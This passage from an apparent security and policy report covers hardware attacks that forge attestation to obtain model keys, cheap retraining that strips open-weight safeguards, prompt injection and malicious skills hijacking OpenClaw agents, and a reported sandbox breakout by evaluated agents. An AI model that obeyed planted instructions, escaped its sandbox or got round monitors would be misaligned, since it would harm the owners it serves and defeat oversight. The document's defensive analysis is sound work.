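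NVIDIA's design should stop an administrator from reading the protected memory, a thief from using weights copied off a disk, and anyone from inspecting the virtual machine with ordinary debugging tools. NVIDIA says the design does not cover flaws in the inference program that let an attacker run code inside the virtual machine, where the decrypted weights are held. NVIDIA also excludes a corrupt administrator at the key-release service, harmful software from the model developer, applications that write private prompts to a log, side channels (clues such as timing or power use), and physical attacks.

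### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In the autumn of 2025, university researchers showed that the exclusion of physical attacks matters by carrying out three of them. In each, they placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory, which holds encrypted data while a protected program runs.

| Attack | What the researchers tested | Equipment cost | What the protection lost |
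|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | About $50 | On Intel, the secrecy and integrity of protected memory; on AMD, reliable attestation |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on a server with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The secret key with which the machine signs its attestation evidence |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in a protected AMD virtual machine |

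SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are the chipmakers' names for their protected environments. SGX protects a single program, while the other two protect whole virtual machines.

The loss of a machine's attestation key is especially serious because it can give an attacker more than the contents of that machine's memory. With the key, the attacker can sign false evidence that an unprotected program is running in a protected environment. A key-release service that accepts the evidence will send the decryption key to a program the attacker controls. As Pogorelec notes in connection with the Weight Custody Manifest, it is impossible to tell from a valid signature whether someone has extracted the key that made it.

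TEE.fail also used stolen Intel keys to undermine attestation for NVIDIA's graphics chips, so that an AI job could appear to be protected when it was not. This did not require breaking the graphics chip's own memory protection, because the chip depends on the processor next to it, and the processor's evidence was false.

These researchers worked on their own machines and did not steal a commercial AI model. A thief would still need considerable skill to turn their results into a usable copy of a large model's weights. But the equipment fits within the $1,000 budget of the weakest attacker on RAND's scale of security levels, and its cost is negligible for someone who has bought a server with eight data-centre chips.

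Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel pointed to an integrity mode on some newer server processors that can help against attacks like Battering RAM, which tamper with memory. It does less against TEE.fail, which observes encrypted data without needing to change it. The underlying weakness is that these processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way each time, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The chipmakers chose this method because it is fast enough for servers with large amounts of memory. Removing the weakness would require new hardware, and in September 2026 OPAQUE was still referring users to the research instead of claiming a solution.

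In a guarded data centre, an attacker has to get past locks, cameras and other staff before attaching anything to a server. On a customer's premises, the customer controls the locks and cameras and may be the attacker. The customer can take a server out of service for a month, describe the work as maintenance, and try again if the first attempt fails. The developer also can no longer enforce its limit on outbound data, because the customer controls the network.

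The risk varies with the arrangement. With Google's connected product, the customer buys the server, which uses DDR5 memory and Intel's attestation service, so TEE.fail is the most relevant of the three attacks. With AI Factories, AWS staff run the machines, so anyone who wanted to fit a device would have to avoid the staff. But the customer owns the building, so AWS staff would need to control access to the racks as well as to the software.

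Developers can take several precautions without waiting for new chips. The key-release service can accept evidence only from registered machines, which stops an attacker from using a key taken from an unrelated server. Google already collects each server's identification numbers before installation, which could support a list of registered machines. Tamper-evident seals, cameras outside the customer's control and unannounced inspections make it harder to open a registered machine unnoticed. Developers can also keep their most capable models off sites where the customer has unsupervised access to the hardware.

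### How long a withdrawn model keeps running

A developer may approve a machine and later learn that it has a serious flaw. If the key-release service checks the machine only at start-up, the model could run for months based on the original evidence. Microsoft therefore recommends a renewable lease, which is permission to run a model that expires unless fresh evidence still matches the approved state.

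Once the weights are in memory, withholding the key no longer stops the model. Software inside the virtual machine has to detect that the lease has expired, stop inference and erase the weights from memory. Attestation covers this software too, so if a customer removed it, the virtual machine would no longer pass the check.

If each site renews its 24-hour lease at the last moment, a site whose permission is withdrawn runs for up to 24 more hours, or 12 on average if the withdrawal comes at a random time. A disconnected site with a 30-day lease runs for up to 30 days, or 15 on average. Google's half-hour limit works like a very short lease, since a customer who unplugs the network cable can run the model for only 30 more minutes.

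Short leases make outages worse. If a site waits until its lease is about to expire and the key-release service happens to be down, the model stops although nobody has done anything wrong. Sites can renew earlier and keep retrying, which changes the figures:

| Lease | When the site renews | Longest run after withdrawal | Average run after withdrawal | Outage the site is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
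| 30 minutes | Continuously | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | At expiry | 24 hours | 12 hours | None |
| 24 hours | Every 12 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| 30 days | At expiry | 30 days | 15 days | None |
| 30 days | Every 15 days | 30 days | 22.5 days | 15 days |

Early renewal raises the average time left because each renewal starts a full new term. If the term is 24 hours, a site that renews every 12 hours always has between 12 and 24 hours left.

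Suppose 1,000 sites depend on the key-release service and it fails for six hours. With 24-hour leases renewed at expiry, about 250 sites' leases expire during the outage, and those sites lose the model for three hours on average. With 24-hour leases renewed every 12 hours, no site loses the model. With the 30-minute limit, all 1,000 sites lose it after half an hour, for five and a half hours.

The same grace period applies to an honest customer whose connection has failed and a dishonest one who has unplugged the cable, and the developer cannot tell them apart at first. The right length depends on how much harm could come from a few more hours of misuse and how much from an interruption. A bank that uses a model to draft reports can tolerate a short lease. A hospital that uses one to sort emergency cases needs a longer lease or a fallback, such as a smaller open-weight model that runs without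 a lease.

About twelve times a year, someone has to carry the evidence out of a disconnected site and bring the new permission back. If the journey takes two days each way, the evidence is about four days old when the permission arrives. The site also needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back. Otherwise the owner could keep resetting the date so that the lease never expires.

A lease does nothing about weights that someone has already extracted. The stolen copy doesn't expire and runs without contacting the key-release service, so refusing to renew the lease stops only the protected copy.

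### Monitoring a model whose developer sees nothing

In NVIDIA's design, the developer sees neither the prompts nor the outputs. Customers want this privacy, but it removes the developer's usual way of noticing that someone is using its model to plan an attack or write malicious software. Even a developer that received alerts from one site would have trouble spotting someone who spread the work across several customers' systems, because no one would see all of it.

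The developer also can no longer observe distillation, in which a customer trains a cheaper model on the original model's answers. Google's air-gapped terms forbid customers from using outputs to build similar models, and let Google suspend a customer on suspicion alone. But Google receives no record of questions or answers from a disconnected site, so it would have little basis for suspicion.

Customers can do the monitoring themselves. Sambi describes a Google tool that logs every inference request on the customer's site, so the records may already exist. When the customer's security team reviews them, the developer learns only what the team chooses to report. Customer monitoring works reasonably well against a rogue employee but fails when the organisation itself is behind the misuse.

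The developer can rely less on the customer's honesty by putting a monitor inside the protected area. This monitor can be a smaller program that runs beside the model, screens prompts and outputs, and blocks dangerous ones. It can also read the model's chain of thought and internal computations, which never leave the host. Attestation confirms that the customer has not removed or altered the monitor. A monitor that only blocks requests reveals nothing to outsiders, but this also means that nobody investigates, and a persistent user can keep rewording a request until one version gets through.

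The monitor could send the developer a daily count of blocked requests. At a site with 200,000 prompts a day, a monitor that wrongly blocks one in a thousand would produce about 200 false alarms a day. If three users made real attempts to get help with a weapon, the count would rise to about 203, which is well within ordinary daily variation. Counts by category would help more, but they would also reveal more about the customer's work. For example, they could show that a law firm's questions about explosives had tripled, which the firm might want to keep private.

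Someone usually has to read a conversation to tell a real attack from a false alarm. The monitor could send the developer only the conversations it flags. In the example, this would keep 99.9 per cent of prompts private but expose about 200 innocent ones a day, and those may contain the information that a bank or a defence ministry needs to protect. An independent reviewer could read the flagged conversations instead and tell the developer only about confirmed misuse. Flagged conversations could also stay on site in an encrypted log that opens only when the customer and the reviewer both supply a key. A guilty customer would refuse to supply its key unless the contract made refusal a reason to end the lease.

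The customer has its own concern, because the developer supplies the monitor, which reads everything. NVIDIA says the design does not cover the threat of a malicious software image from the model developer. For sensitive sites, it suggests source-code review, outside audits or builds that others can reproduce to confirm that the program matches its published source. The customer should also route all reports through a gateway where it can check that they contain only what the contract allows.

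A dishonest customer could use that gateway to block the reports. To deter this, the developer can tie the reports to the lease. The monitor signs each report inside the protected area, and the key-release service renews the lease only after receiving every report since the last renewal. A customer who blocks reports then loses the model when the lease runs out, within 24 hours in the first example above and within 30 days on the disconnected site.

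## Building safeguards into weights that anyone can download

A lease works only while the weights stay locked inside hardware the developer trusts. Once the developer publishes them, anyone can run the model without a key, and the only safeguards certain to reach every user are those in the weights. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, suppress an ability after training, train the model to resist later changes, or mark the model so others can recognise it. At best, these methods have raised the computing cost of restoring a removed ability from almost nothing to under $100, though suitable training data may cost an attacker far more.

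### Why refusals give weak protection

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous general collection. The developer then shapes its behaviour in post-training, partly by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training affects when the model shares its knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge from the weights.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that someone who holds the weights can skip a hosted service's filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. People have already published thousands of text models altered to disable their safeguards. Even retraining for an innocent purpose can weaken refusals.

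Refusals can also fail without retraining. According to TechInformed, government testers found that the safeguards in Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from trying to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

Refusals and filters are still worth including. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, users can trivially disable a filter released with a model, but it should prevent some accidents and stop some unsophisticated users. Other developers can also build the filter into their products.

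### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A model can't provide information it never learned, even after someone removes its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They filtered the data to try to keep the models from learning about biological weapons, using less hazardous biology as a stand-in.

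The filter screened pretraining documents in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list, and passed about 92 per cent of documents without further review. A small AI classifier then judged the rest, using less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught, about 8 per cent of the documents, including many harmless ones.

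O'Brien and colleagues measured the remaining knowledge with multiple-choice questions. They first repaired the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent. On the harder of their two repaired versions, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, although such tests could miss subtler damage.

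The researchers then retrained the filtered models on biology papers from the removed field for 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), or 305 million tokens. The models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards did. Retraining on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge.

But a training run of 10,000 steps costs only about $50, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100, which is within the $1,000 budget of the weakest attacker on RAND's scale. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model.

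O'Brien and colleagues think getting data could be the main obstacle for attackers. Experts spent more than $200,000 on the research datasets and tests used in the team's experiment, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how good an attacker's data has to be. The difficulty of getting data would also have to stop every capable group, since any one of them could publish the restored model.

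Filtering has a second weakness, which people can exploit without retraining the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. An agent with web search could therefore look up some of what its developer removed. A person could do the same search without the model, so the extra danger may be small when the material is easy to find and understand. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that nobody has directly tested whether a large model is also worse at searching a field it knows little about.

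Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. In other researchers' work, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts from a small share of documents to help with a weapon, but can be offensive without any special knowledge.

Maiwald and colleagues tested whether filtering still works as models grow. They trained protein models, which can predict how a mutation will change a protein, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models' predictions of mutation effects improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered models' on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. The filter therefore reduced performance on viral proteins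 more in larger models, although much of the effect came from a single family, the retroviruses.

Retraining on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The restored models that the researchers checked had become slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this would matter little to someone who wanted to use the model for work on viruses.

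If a developer removes an ability by filtering its training data, its legitimate users lose that ability too. Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative that concentrates the sensitive knowledge in a small part of the weights during training. The developer can then remove that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved users.

### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires a developer to retrain the model from scratch, which can be extremely expensive. With unlearning, the developer instead trains a finished model further, aiming to disrupt its internal computations on a dangerous subject while keeping them unchanged on everything else.

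O'Brien and colleagues tested one such method, circuit breaking, against their filters. Before any tampering, it suppressed the biology knowledge about as well as filtering and did similarly little damage to general ability. It worked better than filtering when the prompt contained the answer, because it also disrupted the model's use of information in the prompt. But the protection quickly disappeared when the researchers retrained the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. A company that adapted the model for customer service could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

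Combining the two methods helped against several attacks. But none of the models withstood retraining followed by questions with the answer in the prompt.

Unlearning methods look much stronger in their developers' tests than in independent ones. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of retraining examples. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. The UK institute's estimate is lower still, at dozens of examples and a few minutes.

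### Training a model to resist alteration

A developer can also simulate attacks during training, altering the model as an attacker would and adjusting the weights so that the alterations achieve less. The trained model may still be weak against attacks that differ from the simulated ones, and Casper and colleagues note that each of these methods has trained against only a narrow range of attacks. They also found that when a defence survived repeated retraining, the model usually lost much of its general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, a prominent method of this kind, because it was expensive and delicate and had done badly in earlier outside tests.

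More recent work builds in the resistance during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20 per cent of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

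They then retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about one billion parameters. The last two columns show how much useful ability was lost compared with an unfiltered model, so higher numbers are worse.

| Method | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Added error on biology questions | Added error on general text |
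|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 100,000 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 150,000 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| Filtering individual words and word parts | 230,000 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| DETER | 2,090,000 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

DETER lasted about 20 times as long as document filtering and did only slightly more damage to biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. Its advantage was only three times at 113 million parameters and grew with model size. If the trend continues, suppression during pretraining could matter a good deal for large models, but nobody has tried it on a model near the size of a frontier model.

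In absolute terms, the protection is weak. Retraining on 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the amount of text used in pretraining, undid DETER. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that their retraining budgets are small and that every method failed within them.

Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study but resisted 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. These figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and subjects and defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers in general, and a model can probably improve at that by picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts.

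### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a rare case in which a leading developer published a comparison with and without filtering. According to the Kimi blog, the model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the model's hacking ability rose as that training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the mid-training data, which is used between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks successfully. For the public version, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

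Moonshot then gave each version recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, with the usual defences switched on. It had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. Filtering cut the score on this test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, while K3 scored 33.3 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent of the tasks.

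The new training had raised the score by 57.2 points, and the filter removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The filter looks more effective when measured by the failure rate, which it doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent. That doubling matters less if an attacker can choose among several flaws. With two flaws to try, and if success on one did not affect the other, the attacker would get at least one working exploit 96 per cent of the time with the released model and 99 per cent with the unfiltered one.

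Most of the gain therefore remained even without the security material. General programming practice could explain this, since a model that gets better at reading code and finding errors also gets better at finding flaws to exploit. But K3 had also learned about security before Moonshot began the new training, and Maier does not mention any filtering of the pretraining data. The filter may also have missed some security material. The published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart, so it remains unclear how well a filter would work from the start of pretraining.

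The results still suggest that filtering will help less where a dangerous skill develops from a useful one. Viral proteins form a fairly distinct category, and the filtered protein models fell further behind on them as size increased. Attacking and defending software require much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem for filtering. If general programming ability keeps rising, the next filtered model could easily be better at attacking software than this year's unfiltered one. A developer that filters its data therefore has to measure the dangerous ability again with every release.

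Neither Maier nor Constantin reports testing how much retraining would restore the missing 9.5 points. Outsiders can now test the released weights, but they cannot repeat the comparison without the unfiltered version.

### Marks in models and outputs

Watermarks can help investigators work out which model someone used, though they do not prevent misuse. A watermark in a model's outputs is a hidden pattern, such as a slight preference for certain words, that a detector can recognise. If the pattern is added by the program that runs the model, whoever runs it can switch the pattern off. Developers can instead build a watermark into the weights, either by teaching the model an unusual response to a secret prompt or by adding a faint numerical signature to its parameters.

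These marks also have to survive ordinary use, in which people compress downloaded models, retrain them and merge them with others. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which such changes made output watermarks undetectable. Some marks in the weights are more durable, but an attacker can still remove them by combining several changes or by training a new model on the marked model's answers. Researchers have no standard test of durability, so developers' claims are hard to compare. A stronger mark is also easier to notice and more likely to affect the model's answers.

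Descent tests, which need no embedded mark, compare the weights of two models statistically to judge whether one came from the other or they were trained separately. Comparing one pair takes little computation, but a complete family tree of 10,000 models would need about 50 million comparisons. Checking each new model against 100 well-known ones is more practical. Even so, 1,000 uploads a day would mean 100,000 checks, and a test that gave a false match once in every 10,000 checks would produce about ten a day. Current methods also work poorly on models with several parents.

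A third approach, proof of training, would let a developer show cryptographically that it had followed a particular training procedure, such as leaving out certain documents, without revealing its data. Producing such a proof for a large model currently takes far too much computing power.

The UK institute compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though people can evade it with some effort. The institute expects the main difficulty to be getting the sites that distribute models to adopt these methods. Marks are most useful for monitoring models after release.

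### The gaps that matter most

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems. Four concern testing models under tampering, and there are three each on training data, training models to resist tampering, staged release and tracing models. The UK institute's researchers rated the available techniques using their own best guesses. They considered careful selection of training data and audits in which the auditor has full access to the model and can alter it to be among the most important.

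Those priorities fit the experimental results. Data selection is the only safeguard discussed here that has withstood thousands of retraining steps without obvious damage to the model's other abilities. Full-access audits are the way to find out whether it has worked on a particular model. Better watermarks would help investigators, but they would not make the weights less dangerous.

Three of the 16 problems bear most directly on whether a safeguard in the weights can prevent serious harm. The first is the overlap between attack and defence, which determines whether filtering can work for hacking at all. The second, equally pressing, is retrieval, because agents routinely read documents and search the web, and no known safeguard survives both retraining and a helpful document. The third is that researchers do not know whether any achievable resistance to retraining would be a real barrier,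 since a run of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Measuring how hard it is to obtain good retraining data would help answer this and would not require a new defence.

Public reporting has lagged behind the research. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families, each from a different developer. Six developers described some selection of training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported tests of deliberate retraining, for gpt-oss, and none of the ten mentioned training models to resist it or methods for tracing them. Developers may have done more than they reported, but customers and regulators cannot rely on undisclosed work.

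### How to judge a developer's claim

If a developer claims that filtering the training data has left its new open-weight model unable to help with biological weapons, a reader can check the claim by asking who tested the model, how much they retrained it, which abilities they measured and what result would have counted as failure.

People who didn't build the safeguard should test it, because unlearning methods fail much sooner under outside attack. These testers need the weights and, ideally, an unfiltered version of the model for comparison. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer says it excluded exploit collections, malware code and descriptions of attackers' methods from training. It also reports that hacking evaluations by Irregular, an outside security company, put Beam roughly level with comparable open-weight models. These results are useful evidence of what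 the finished model can do, but without an unfiltered version to compare against, they don't show how much the exclusions contributed.

Testers should use the same retraining budget as a realistic attacker. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, $1,000 buys 250 hours on an H100 chip, more than twelve times what it took to restore their largest model. Retraining for only 100 steps is a weak test of a safeguard, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand. Testers should also retrain the model on harmless material, because ordinary customers will do the same.

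Tests of filtering and unlearning should cover realistic tasks as well as multiple-choice questions, with relevant documents and tools available to the model. They should also measure the useful abilities closest to the dangerous one, such as ordinary biology or defensive security, because these methods are most likely to damage those abilities.

The developer should publish its definition of failure before testing begins. One reasonable definition is that the retrained model regains half the difference in score between the filtered and unfiltered versions, which for Kimi K3.1 Pro would mean scoring about 86 per cent. But a model that stayed at 81 per cent would pass, even though it could still write working exploits for most of the flaws in the test. The retrained model therefore also has to stay below the fixed threshold for release, however little the retraining added.

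## Confining an agent on the machine where it acts

An agent can use the files, passwords and network connections of the machine where it runs, even when its model stays in a data centre. If the agent reads an email or web page in which a stranger has planted instructions, it may use that access against the machine's owner. Confining the agent on that machine limits the damage.

CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* warns that such text could turn a badly configured agent on a company computer into a back door for attackers. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tried 205 attacks on QClaw, a variant of the personal agent OpenClaw, and 113 worked. Attempts to get passwords and other credentials succeeded 86 per cent of the time, and attempts to send data out 80 per cent.

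### How fast OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, connects an AI model to a person's files, email, calendar and other accounts. The owner sends it requests through an ordinary chat app. It started as a weekend project, and about two months later its site drew two million visitors in a week.

Many owners put their copy of OpenClaw on the open internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of exposed copies rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week at the end of January 2026. Censys searched for web pages with either of the program's earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot, in the title. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, scanned OpenClaw's usual network port every day from 27 January to 8 February and found more than 30,000 distinct copies, including some that had gone offline by the end of that period.

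The security company SecurityScorecard found exposed OpenClaw control panels at 28,663 internet addresses, and its count of OpenClaw copies passed 40,000 during the research (SiliconANGLE, *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits*, 2026). Three days after that article, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) gave SecurityScorecard's figure as more than 135,000.

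Later counts disagree even when they come from the same search engine. Claw Times reports that Etay Maor of Cato Networks got a count of almost 500,000 when he searched Censys for OpenClaw during an interview at the RSAC 2026 security conference. On 31 March a narrower Censys query, limited to copies that had just responded, returned 63,070. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compares this with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure had fallen by 53 per cent. Comparing counts that two organisations made with different methods is a poor way to measure a fall, as it was with the earlier counts of exposed model servers. CyberDesserts' warning that a copy still has all its permissions after it disappears from a scan is sounder.

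Reports also differ on why so many copies were exposed. Constantinescu writes that OpenClaw accepted connections from anywhere by default, but according to Censys and OpenClaw's own documentation, it accepted only local ones. Cruz's account supports the second version, since it describes owners who changed the setting to reach their assistant from anywhere and then worked around the warnings. Most of the copies Censys saw still required an access token, but Cruz found that OpenClaw would accept a single letter as a token.

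### Malicious add-ons and missed updates

Owners extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of instructions, and sometimes code, from a marketplace called ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that anyone with a week-old account could publish one. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on the site and found that 341, or 12 per cent, were malicious. By 16 February it had found 824 among more than 10,700. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites another team's count of at least 1,184 malicious skills, all from twelve accounts.

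Most of the malicious skills in Koi's first audit told the user to start by installing another program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. ClawHub then began to screen skills automatically, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May. One fetched a list of financial products from its publisher's website each time it ran and told the agent to recommend them. The publisher could change the list at any time, so checking the skill before installation would not have shown what it would recommend later.

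Skills are hard to screen because the harmful part may be an ordinary sentence addressed to the model, which tools that look for malicious code can miss (*ASTELD*, 2026). *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a test of three scanners on 67,453 submitted skills. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, only 0.69 per cent were flagged by all three, and more than 80 per cent were flagged by only one. Some of these flags may have been false alarms, but a pass from one scanner is still weak evidence that a skill is safe.

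Nobody can patch or switch off all copies of OpenClaw centrally. According to OpenClaw's *Automatic updates*, a copy updates itself only if its owner has turned that feature on. Owners who update by hand have had to keep up with 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May, nearly six a day.

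A release on 29 January fixed several serious flaws, but 78 per cent of the exposed copies in SecurityScorecard's February data were still running older versions, according to Heal Security. SiliconANGLE's report came only eleven days after the release, but even a short delay in updating was risky because working attack code was already public.

Employers and governments can still forbid the program on machines they control. CyberDesserts reports that, in March, Chinese authorities restricted state-run companies and government agencies from installing it on office devices.

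### Seven controls, in the order to add them

An owner can confine the agent in layers, working inward from the account it runs under. Each control makes the agent less useful in some way and can fail without an obvious error message.

| Control | Cost in usefulness | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The owner has to share files and calendars one by one | A personal login, or a file nobody shared, appears in the agent's account |
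| Sandbox | The agent cannot use most programs on the machine | Files change outside the shared folder, or commands run directly on the host |
| Short list of network addresses | The agent cannot browse freely | Repeated attempts to reach other addresses, or unusually large uploads to permitted ones |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Long jobs stop if renewal fails | A credential works after its job has ended, or from another machine |
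| Mediator outside the model | Someone has to write rules, and unusual but legitimate requests fail | An outside service records an action that the mediator never approved |
| Human approval | Work waits until a person is free | Approvals arrive within seconds and nobody ever refuses |
| Independent stop control | Work stops halfway and someone has to clean up | A process, scheduled task or login survives a practice shutdown |

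The agent should have separate accounts for more than the operating system. For an agent shared by a company team, OpenClaw recommends a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container with its own browser profile and accounts. It warns against signing the agent in to anyone's personal Apple account, Google account or password manager. Anyone who can message a shared agent can use whatever it has access to, so that should not include one employee's private mail.

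A separate account also limits what the installer can find. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, the new guided set-up begins by scanning the machine for the owner's existing AI accounts and keys.

### Containers and virtual machines

A sandbox is usually either a container or a virtual machine. A container separates a group of programs from the rest of the computer, but those programs still use the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. An attacker who finds a flaw in that kernel may be able to escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the attacker would also have to break the software that simulates its hardware, which usually exposes less to attack than a kernel does.

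Virtual machines need more memory than containers and start more slowly. A container is a reasonable choice for an agent that sorts the owner's photographs, but an agent that opens attachments from strangers or installs skills should run in a virtual machine or on a spare computer. None of these protects a folder that the owner has given the agent permission to change.

OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes a container with strict default settings, which give the agent no network connection, no administrator rights and no way to alter system files. However, OpenClaw by default leaves sandboxing off and runs commands directly on the host without asking for approval. An owner can also configure the sandbox but forget to turn it on, which OpenClaw's audit command checks for.

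A sandbox can also have flaws. Techzine lists an escape from OpenClaw's container among the flaws fixed on 29 January, and The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* reports more problems involving the sandbox. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July, so owners should test a sandbox before they trust it and again after every update. A simple test is to ask the agent to read a harmless file placed outside the sandbox and to contact an address that is not on the list.

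### Network addresses and credentials

A firewall outside the sandbox should enforce the list of allowed addresses, so that the agent cannot edit the list. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's protective layer for OpenClaw, works this way. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* explains that NemoClaw blocks a connection to any unlisted address and asks the operator whether to allow it. NemoClaw also lets the agent write to only two folders.

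Stolen data can still be sent to a permitted address. The default list of permitted addresses in NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) includes GitHub, ClawHub and the messaging service Telegram, where attackers can open accounts. Unit 42 describes early malicious skills that sent cryptocurrency keys out through Telegram. Checking only the address would have let that traffic through, so owners should remove every service the agent does not need and monitor how much data goes to the rest.

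An agent's credentials determine what an intruder gains by taking it over. An agent that only summarises mail needs permission to read one mailbox, but not to send or delete messages. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes an optional arrangement in which a job runs on a temporary cloud machine with credentials that expire after ten minutes. The machine holds no lasting password for the model provider, GitHub or the cloud company, so a thief who copied its credentials would have to use them before they expired.

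Credentials on the owner's machine can be much less secure. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, says OpenClaw's new local store does not encrypt the secrets it saves.

### Letting the model recommend and the mediator decide

In September 2026 Microsoft put the principle for agents in one sentence: "Model output should recommend actions, not authorize them." A mediator, which is ordinary software outside the model, makes the decision using fixed rules:

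1. The agent proposes an action in a set form, such as "send this file to this customer".
2. The mediator checks that the action is on its list, that the file and the recipient are within the permitted range, and that the agent has not exceeded its limit for the hour or day.
3. If everything passes, the mediator releases a credential for that action. Otherwise it refuses.

Microsoft reasons that planted instructions will sometimes get through, and that a model may respond differently to the same input each time. Good test results therefore cannot guarantee what the model will do next. Microsoft also specifies that the mediator is not another model, since text that fooled the agent might also fool a second model. A fixed rule against payments to unknown accounts blocks them however persuasive the request is.

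The rules only help if the agent cannot change them. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, describes an attack in which a single click on a malicious link could let an intruder change OpenClaw's settings, turn off user confirmation and run commands on the host. A separate flaw let the agent change some settings itself. OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws, records that OpenClaw replaced its list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones. This is safer because it blocks changes to a dangerous new setting even if nobody remembers to forbid them.

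A mediator must also carry out exactly what it checked. The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw and found 24 flaws, two of them high-severity. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), one recurring problem was that the program checked one thing and then acted on something slightly different.

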